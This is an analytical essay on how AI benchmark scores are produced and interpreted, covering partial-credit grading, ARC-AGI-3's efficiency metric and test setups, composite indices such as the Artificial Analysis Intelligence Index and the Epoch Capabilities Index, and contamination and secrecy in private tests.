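Partial credit changes what the score means. Each ExpertCrowd-SWE task has a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. If a patch meets criteria worth 0.85 but lacks something essential, the grader might limit its score to 0.60. If the patch also breaks a rule that the author made absolute, such as leaving the project's own tests alone, it gets 0. Partial credit separates weaker models that pass/fail grading would bunch together. Four of the seven models got full credit on only 1.0–3.8% of their attempts, but their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. However,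 readers could easily mistake Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% for the share of tasks it solved. It fully solved the task in only about a quarter of its attempts.

The range of difficulty mainly affects how clearly a test separates models. The human solutions in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines of code on average, while the median solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471. Toptal also selected its final tasks because they were hard for current models. This allows larger differences between models' scores, but makes the scores a poor guide to how models would do on ordinary programming work. The small number of tasks also makes the ranking less certain. A different set of 100 similar tasks could raise or lower a model's score by 3 to 6 points, much more than repeating the same tasks would.

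A wider gap on a hard test does not always mean a bigger difference in ability. In June 2026 Anthropic also reported results on FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition. On its Diamond set, Claude Fable 5 passed 30.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%, a gap of almost 16 points. On SWE-bench Verified they scored 95% and 88.6%, a gap of 6.4 points. Yet Fable 5 had about 2.5 times the odds of success on both tests. A few faulty tasks matter less on the harder test, though. On SWE-bench Verified, 6.4 points is only 32 tasks, so the entire gap could come from the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty.

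## ARC-AGI-3: what the scoring rule and the test setup did to the scores

SWE-bench Verified gives a patch either full credit or none, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, gives partial credit, but its scoring rule can have a similar effect. Its results also depend heavily on how much a model can remember during a game.

### All-or-nothing scoring

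In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew, and called these abilities "emergent". On a task such as adding long numbers, smaller models scored near zero and a larger one did well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

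Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If mistakes in different digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A developer that raises its model's accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% gains only 11 points on this test. Going from 80% to 99% gains another 79 points. With 100 questions, a model at 50% would probably get none right, so it would seem unable to do the task at all.

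Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real results. When they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how close they were to the right answer, the improvement became gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made image models appear to improve suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

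But some tasks are all-or-nothing for the user. Someone who dials a phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger, so accuracy per digit matters little to them. The right-hand column of the table is therefore more useful to customers, and the left-hand one to researchers who want to know whether models are improving. A gradual metric can also be hard to find, because a mathematical proof or a computer program has no obvious equivalent of a digit.

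Later work on predicting task scores has had mixed results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that were predictable from weaker models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explained that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, as well as to the right one. Du and colleagues (2024) found that, even with metrics that gave partial credit, some abilities appeared only once pretraining loss, a smooth measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a threshold. The metric therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them.

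### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as the successor to its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it.

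Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The games avoid letters, numbers and recognisable objects, so knowledge of language or culture should not help much either. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games for its official tests of developers' models and keeps another 55 for its prize competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Keeping them hidden and different protects against contamination, but outsiders cannot repeat the official tests. *Schema* (2026), which presents an AI agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar games, notes that ARC Prize does not release the hidden games for general academic use, so its experiments cover only the public ones.

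ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize normally tested a game on about ten people and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person did much worse. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, 145 of which (42%) succeeded. Two of the games had only two solvers each.

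### The scoring rule

ARC Prize's metric, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they needed and uses the middle person's count (the third-best if four or five people finished). People who got stuck are excluded, so the baseline reflects a typical successful player.

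If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. (The formula printed in the paper applies the maximum before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.)

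Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An unfinished level counts as 0. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed. The total score is the average over all games.

Every key press or click counts as an action, for people and models alike. So does restarting a level, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can reason or compute for as long as it likes without losing points. Thinking does not lower people's scores either, but they had only about 20 minutes per game.

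For example, suppose a game has five levels, with weights that add up to 15, and a human baseline of 20 actions per level. Model A finishes all five levels but takes 40 actions on each, so it scores 25% on every level and on the game as a whole. Model B finishes each of the first four levels in 20 actions but never finishes the fifth, so its game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 67%. A plain count of games solved would reverse the ranking, giving A 1 and B 0.

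A model can get a perfect score while doing worse than the baseline on some levels, although ARC Prize says a perfect score means the model matched or beat the baseline on every level. In this example, a model that scored 115% on levels 2 to 5 could take five times as many actions as the baseline on level 1 and still get 100% for the game.

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule in April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best person on each level, and the maximum level score was 100%. ARC Prize found that luck affected this baseline too much, because in at least one game an early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to match. It also found that players could easily beat the baseline on most levels and still lose points overall because of one bad level. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

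### Why efficiency counts

If the score only counted games solved, a program could earn credit by trying random actions until it finished some levels, without understanding them. This is a realistic worry because the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest explored as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a solution, and the winner scored 12.58%. ARC Prize defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that needs a thousand actions to learn what a person learns in twenty should score much lower. Actions can also be expensive or dangerous outside a game, for example when a robot is learning to handle glass.

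ARC Prize also chose to square the ratio. Without squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit. ARC Prize considered this too generous because it wanted a wider gap between the scores of models close to human efficiency and those of other models.

But squaring can also make steady progress look sudden. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Suppose a developer releases four models, each twice as efficient as the last. The first needs eight times as many actions as people on every level, and the others need four times, twice and the same number. They score 0%, 6%, 25% and 100%. If the models had unlimited actions, a plain count of games solved would give all four 100% and show no progress.

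### The launch scores

At launch, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The paper lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave a different order in March, with Gemini first at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The April changes made the scoring rule more lenient, so they can't explain GPT-5.4's lower score in the paper. Different runs or settings are a more likely reason. These scores aren't useful for judging which developer was ahead.

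Headlines that compared these figures with 100% for humans exaggerated the gap, because the human figure was the share of games that at least two people had solved, while the models' figures measured efficiency. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games under the rule used for the models. That is still far above 0.5%, even allowing for the greater difficulty of the semi-private games.

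The scores were low mainly because models left levels unfinished, not because of the squaring. A model that finished every level just before the cut-off, using five times as many actions as people, would have scored 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, so it finished at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, as in the scoring rule. Models might have finished some more levels, slowly, without the cut-off. ARC Prize says the cut-off has a negligible effect on the score. That is true under this rule, but the cut-off could have noticeably reduced the number of games solved.

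The test setup is a more promising explanation. ARC Prize used the same short prompt to tell every model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The models had no tools for running code or keeping records, unless their developers supplied some behind the scenes. ARC Prize kept the setup simple because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a clever setup might mostly reflect its builders' intelligence. To illustrate the extreme case, ARC Prize released a program that can score 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

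In early tests, researchers built setups around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the other public games. A team at Duke University let Opus 4.6 write Python code to search its record of past moves. With this help, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the help. ARC Prize concluded that specially built setups do not carry over to new games.

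That conclusion seems too strong. TR87 was not among the three games that the researchers targeted, so the Duke setup apparently carried over to at least one new game. BP35 was one of the hardest public games for people. Only 2 of 14 participants solved it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The setup may have failed on BP35 simply because the game is hard.

Critics who said that the launch scores hid real ability were partly right, because Opus 4.6 could learn at least one unfamiliar game well when it had a good way to consult its own history. With a minimal setup, however, the leading models of March 2026 could hardly play these games, while ordinary people could often solve them without preparation. The scores don't measure what those models could do inside a well-designed product.

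### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had completed a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. Bigio and Sanders blamed the test setup in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

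The official test setup had two problems. First, GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it acts, and the setup discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Second, the setup dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It spent less time reasoning before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch.

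The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by the same proportion as its public score, it would have risen from 7.8% to about 22%, still behind Opus 5. This rough estimate suggests that the setup explained a large part of Anthropic's lead, but not all of it.

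François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He said that general settings available to any customer are allowed, but setups built for the benchmark are not. He saw "a potential parity issue" if developers use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are reported. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, Anthropic would have had an advantage even though the prompt and rules were the same.

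If the settings behind OpenAI's result had also tripled GPT-5.4's launch score of 0.2%, the model would have scored only 0.6% and still seemed barely able to play. The settings might have helped GPT-5.4 by more or less than they helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training on similar games may also have raised Opus 5's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic could have done this because it developed the model after ARC Prize had made the game format public. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unusual way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having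 practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but they don't establish what Anthropic used for training.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it in two ways. The standard setup let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, kept the model's private reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks:

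| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The model and the games were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the setup. In the standard setup, more reasoning helped a great deal, and it also made the runs cheaper because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That run can have had little private reasoning to preserve, so the advantage presumably came from how the adapter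 kept the record of the game.

The 62.7% therefore understates Astra's ability to learn the games. Astra lost most of the missing points because it played with a poor memory, not because it couldn't work out the rules. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapter is arguably the fairer setup for comparing Astra with people.

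The 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can solve unfamiliar games of this kind in as few actions as people, or fewer. It doesn't show that Astra can solve them as cheaply. The run cost about $340 per game, assuming the model played each of the 55 games once, while ARC Prize paid its human participants less than $20 per game on average. ARC Prize publishes the cost next to the score but doesn't include it in the score.

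The games are also much simpler than most real work, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human.

The fair comparison uses the standard setup for both models, where the score rose eightfold, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup, and this made the rise look nearly thirteenfold. The Next Web acknowledged making this mistake in its own coverage.

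OpenAI also changed its own figure, from 98.6% in a draft of its announcement to 99.99% in the published version. The first number matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the second is close to ARC Prize's result at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best of several runs. The difference is too small to matter here, but choosing the best run is the same kind of selection that Chatbot Arena allows when developers test many variants in private.

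### Which developer leads

By November 2026, which developer led on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the test setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a Provider Adapter. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

| Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
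| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |

Anthropic leads by almost 9 points if both models use the standard setup, but OpenAI leads by 21 points if each developer is represented by its highest score in the table. The second comparison is unfair to Anthropic because only OpenAI's model had a setup adapted to it. The first may be unfair to OpenAI, whose models lose more than a quarter of their points when they cannot use features available to OpenAI's customers.

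Results from other companies' setups suggest a third answer, that the two developers may be about level. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a setup built by Nvidia. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims almost the same result for Opus 5 with the company's own toolkit for building agents. Outside teams normally have access only to the easier public games, so these results are not comparable with the official ones. They still make it likely that Fable 5.2, a newer and stronger model, would score well above 79% with a suitable setup.

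A 9-point lead on the standard setup is also smaller than it sounds. If both models had finished every level and lost points only through inefficiency, the model scoring 79% would have used about 12% more actions than people, and the one scoring 70.3% about 19% more. If they lost points because they failed some games completely, the gap would be about five games out of 55. Readers can't tell from the total score which case applies, though the difference would matter to a user.

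The standard setup is still useful for comparing models that have to work with a minimal interface, and its scores still have room to rise. The adapter score is more useful to a buyer who plans to use OpenAI's models with the recommended settings. But it can no longer show whether OpenAI's next model is better, because GPT-6 Astra already scored close to the maximum with almost no reasoning.

ARC Prize also holds a separate competition for systems built specifically for these games, and on 4 December 2026 it announced that Tufa Labs had won with 72.56%. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, but the competition uses a different set of hidden games. The winning score also reflects work by people who knew what kind of test was coming, and ARC Prize designed the official setup to exclude such work. Faisal writes that the winning systems are open source and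 can run offline, so they do not depend on access to a developer's best model.

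## Composite indices: one number from many tests

A score on a single test depends heavily on that test's tasks, metric and setup. A composite index combines many tests into one number, so the peculiarities of any one test matter less. Its creators still have to choose and weight the tests, and in the autumn of 2026 these choices affected which developer appeared to lead.

The Intelligence Index, a widely quoted composite, comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the tests itself instead of collecting developers' figures. The index is a weighted average, so a 20-point lead on a test with a weight of 10% adds 2 points to the total. In some tests, AI judges compare two models' work and pick the better one, which produces a rating similar to Chatbot Arena's instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts the rating for one such test, AA-Briefcase, by subtracting 500 and dividing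 by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

### Two revisions in a week

In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice within a week, and the two models ended up tied at 53, although neither had changed. The table shows each test's weight before and after the revisions.

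| Test | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (tasks from 44 occupations) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects, private) | – | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | – | 10% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16% | 10% | 10% (harder edition) |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (work across business software, private) | – | – | 5% |
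| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge, private) | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| CritPt (physics research, private answers) | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 6% | – | – |
| **Claude Fable 5.1's score** | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| **GPT-6 Astra's score** | 61 | 55 | 53 |

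Artificial Analysis (2026) said when it announced version 4.2 that it wanted more realistic tasks and more private tests, which are harder for developers to game, and that GPQA Diamond was saturated. It had planned the changes for months as part of version 5 but held them back to keep the index stable during several major launches. It brought some of them forward because models were improving so quickly.

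The new edition of Terminal-Bench explains part of the tie. In July the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both scored 89% on the old edition, which left little room for either to lead. On the new one, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 59.1% and Fable 5.1 at 52.0%, a difference that gives Astra a 0.7-point advantage on the index. The lower weight of GDPval-AA also helped Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that test. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took 24 turns per task and Fable 5.1 took 60. But the revisions did not consistently favour OpenAI, because Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, the new test with the largest weight.

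A test's influence on the index depends on how far apart it spreads the models as well as on its weight, so weight alone is a poor guide. Astra's rating on AA-Briefcase was about 90 points higher than Sol's. The firm's conversion turns this into 4.5 percentage points, which at a weight of 15% adds 0.7 points to Astra's lead on the index. On the new Terminal-Bench, Astra led Sol by 19.2 percentage points, which at a weight of 10% adds 1.9 points. Terminal-Bench therefore added nearly three times as much to the lead, despite its lower weight. The firm itself determined the spread on AA-Briefcase by choosing to divide ratings by 2,000 instead of, say, 1,000.

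### Changing the yardstick after a launch

Some users objected to the timing. They said the old version had scored Astra about the same as Sol and below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, contradicting other tests and their own experience. A few days later, the index changed and Astra rose to joint first.

The objection has some force even if every change was an improvement. An evaluator that revises its tests only when a result looks wrong will gradually bring its index into line with what people already believe, because errors that produce a plausible ranking will remain uncorrected. The index is then weaker evidence in the cases where it might have surprised people.

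The firm still had good reasons to revise the index. GPQA Diamond and the old Terminal-Bench had stopped separating the best models, and nothing suggests the firm wanted to help OpenAI. It could avoid the suspicion by revising the index on fixed dates, or by publishing old and new scores side by side for a few months. CAISI dealt with the same problem by committing to its benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

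Revisions also make the index useless for tracking progress unless the reader knows which version each score comes from. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3 in January 2026. A chart that combined scores from different versions would show the best models of September 2026, at 53, far below the best model of December 2025. Small revisions can also change scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 when it came out in July and 63 in August, after Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers and switched to a newer edition of τ³-Banking.

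Artificial Analysis estimates the index's margin of error at less than ±1%. That estimate comes from running the same tests repeatedly, so it reflects random variation in the answers but not the effect of the choice of tests, which lowered Fable 5.1's score by 13 points in a week.

A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that this was at its maximum reasoning effort. One setting lower, it tied with its competitors at 62. Costs can differ even when scores are equal. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

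### Version 5 and the open-weight models

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 28 October 2026. For the first time, private tests or tests with hidden answers made up 60% of the weight. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 46. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. The best models with published weights scored 32, including GLM-5.3, which had scored at least 42 under version 4.3.

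IT之家 concludes that the new version removed points that some developers had gained by optimising for public questions. This may be part of the explanation, but judging by the weights, it is probably not the main one. Under version 4.3, 45% of the index was already private, and the gap was only 3 points. The rise to 60% came entirely from one new test, FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15% and grades code changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. To widen the gap by 9 points on its own, this test would have had to increase Kimi's deficit by 60 percentage points compared with the tests it replaced. Kimi scored 25.5% on it, so if the two models had been level before, Opus 5.5 would have needed about 85%, which is very unlikely on such a hard test.

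Two new public tests contributed to the gap. On HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%, which accounts for 3.1 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. If Opus 5.5 did as well as Astra, this test accounts for another 4.4 points. Anyone can read the questions in both tests, so secrecy cannot explain Kimi's low scores on them.

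Contamination could still play some role, because a new public test is almost as good as a private one until developers have had time to train on it. But the new tests were also harder and covered different skills. A developer slightly behind on routine programming may be far behind on scientific research, so an index that gives more weight to research would show a wider gap even if no model was trained on the test questions.

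Open-weight models also do well on some private tests, which contradicts the idea that they only do well on questions they have seen. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. On AutomationBench-AA, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% in September, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60%. Kimi came first on one public test, the new edition of Terminal-Bench, with 67%.

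To measure contamination separately, an evaluator would have to keep everything else the same. It could split a set of equally hard questions at random, publish one half, and test new models on both halves a year later. If one developer's models did much better on the published half and another's did not, contamination would be the likely reason.

### The price of secrecy

Keeping a test private limits contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for faulty questions. OpenAI's engineers could read the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they were able to show that many had unfair tests. If a private benchmark has the same faults, only its maintainers can find them, and they may have little reason to look.

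Tests differ in how much they keep secret. CritPt hides its solutions and grades answers on an official server, but its questions are public, so physicists can at least judge whether they are sensible. Artificial Analysis has published a sample of AA-Briefcase. AutomationBench-AA uses 657 hidden tasks, but Zapier, the company behind it, has published the software and other tasks of the same kind.

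The organization that runs an index may also have interests of its own. Artificial Analysis created both AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of version 5 of the index it publishes. Even an honest organization cannot keep a test completely secret, because to test a closed model it has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them.

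FrontierMath shows how a developer can have undisclosed ties to a benchmark that tests its models. Epoch AI launched this collection of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved.

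Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by running several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best one, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena.

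As a remedy, Epoch set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had learned the other solutions should do worse on these. However, 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is about 7 points on 50 problems and about 3 points on another 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 15 points for us to be fairly confident that the difference was not luck.

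Epoch also tests models itself. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured it at about 10%, far below the 25% announced in December. The gap has innocent explanations. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Still, outsiders needed Epoch's test to learn that the product they could buy did not match the announcement.

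### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An index that keeps replacing its tests needs a way to connect old scores to new ones. In November 2026, Globaia, a data visualisation group, switched its chart of AI progress from the Intelligence Index to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models. Along with version 5, Artificial Analysis had launched its own Progress Index, which uses a method similar to the ECI's and covers models released since November 2022.

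*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes how to "stitch" benchmarks together even when no model has taken all of them. The method gives each AI model a capability C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

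This is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses, with a separate slope for each benchmark. Suppose model A has a capability of 150 and model B has one of 160:

| | Test X (difficulty 150, slope 0.1) | Test Y (difficulty 165, slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 150) | 50% | 5% |
| Model B (capability 160) | 73% | 27% |

The index can compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose A took only test X and B took only test Y. A's score of 50% on X puts A at 150. B's score of 27% on Y puts B at 160, which is 5 points below Y's difficulty. B is therefore 10 points ahead. This comparison is possible only if other models took both tests, because their scores show how much harder Y is than X.

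Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch's software estimates them together with the models' capabilities, by finding the values whose predicted scores come closest to the real ones. Many sets of values fit equally well. For example, adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore needs two points fixed by convention, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one with a score of 80.

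A benchmark's slope determines how long it stays useful. To raise its score from 10% to 90%, a model has to gain 44 index points if the slope is 0.1 but only 11 if it is 0.4. Eleven points is about half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that a steep benchmark probably saturates quickly, while a shallow one can separate models over a wider range.

Nobody sets the ECI's weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If a third of them tested programming, a developer that specialised in programming would do well. The ECI also combines existing results, so it can inherit contamination and faulty tasks from the original tests. Its early scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch adds data and refits the index. Google DeepMind, whose models the ECI ranks, funded the research behind it, and this time Epoch disclosed the funding in the paper.

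Two composites can disagree about the leader. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5 first with 61 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first on the ECI, ahead of Fable 5 with 161 and Opus 5 with 159. The two indices ranked the three models in opposite orders, but both showed them close together, and that finding is more reliable than either ranking.

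### Whether a point always means the same

The ECI can compare models from different years, so people use it to judge whether progress is speeding up. That judgment requires an interval scale, on which a one-point gain represents the same increase in capability at any score. In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that no available measure of AI capability provides one.

A test score only partly reflects the skill the test is meant to measure, and that skill only partly reflects the capability people care about. If both relationships are reasonably strong, a model with a higher score is probably more capable, but either one can distort the size of the difference. A model that moves from 80% to 90% on a law exam has improved, but we can't tell from its score whether it has become slightly or enormously more useful to a law firm.

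The ECI also has this problem, because the curve determines the size of its steps. With the curve above, score increases from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and then 99.3% represent five equal gains in capability. Another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, turns the same scores into gains of 0.62, 0.56, 0.49, 0.43 and 0.38. A developer that had progressed steadily according to the first curve would have slowed by almost 40% according to the second. Test scores alone rarely show which curve is right.

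Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the choice of curve mostly affects details. In practice the effect is smaller than in this example, because the ECI can use benchmarks where a model's score is mid-range.

The more serious problem is that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. If real progress slows but each new benchmark is designed to detect smaller differences between the leading models, scores on the new tests might rise as fast as ever. The ECI can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope.

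Real benchmark scores do not always follow a smooth curve. On SWE-bench Verified, the best scores stalled at around 80%, perhaps because about a sixth of the tasks were faulty, and then jumped to 94%. Fitting a smooth curve to such results can make a property of the test look like a change in the models' rate of progress. If the curves could have any rising shape, the results would still show which model is better, but not by how much.

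Lewis applies similar reasoning to other measures, including pretraining loss and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Chatbot Arena's rating gaps do have a precise meaning, but they predict only how people will vote.

### The replies

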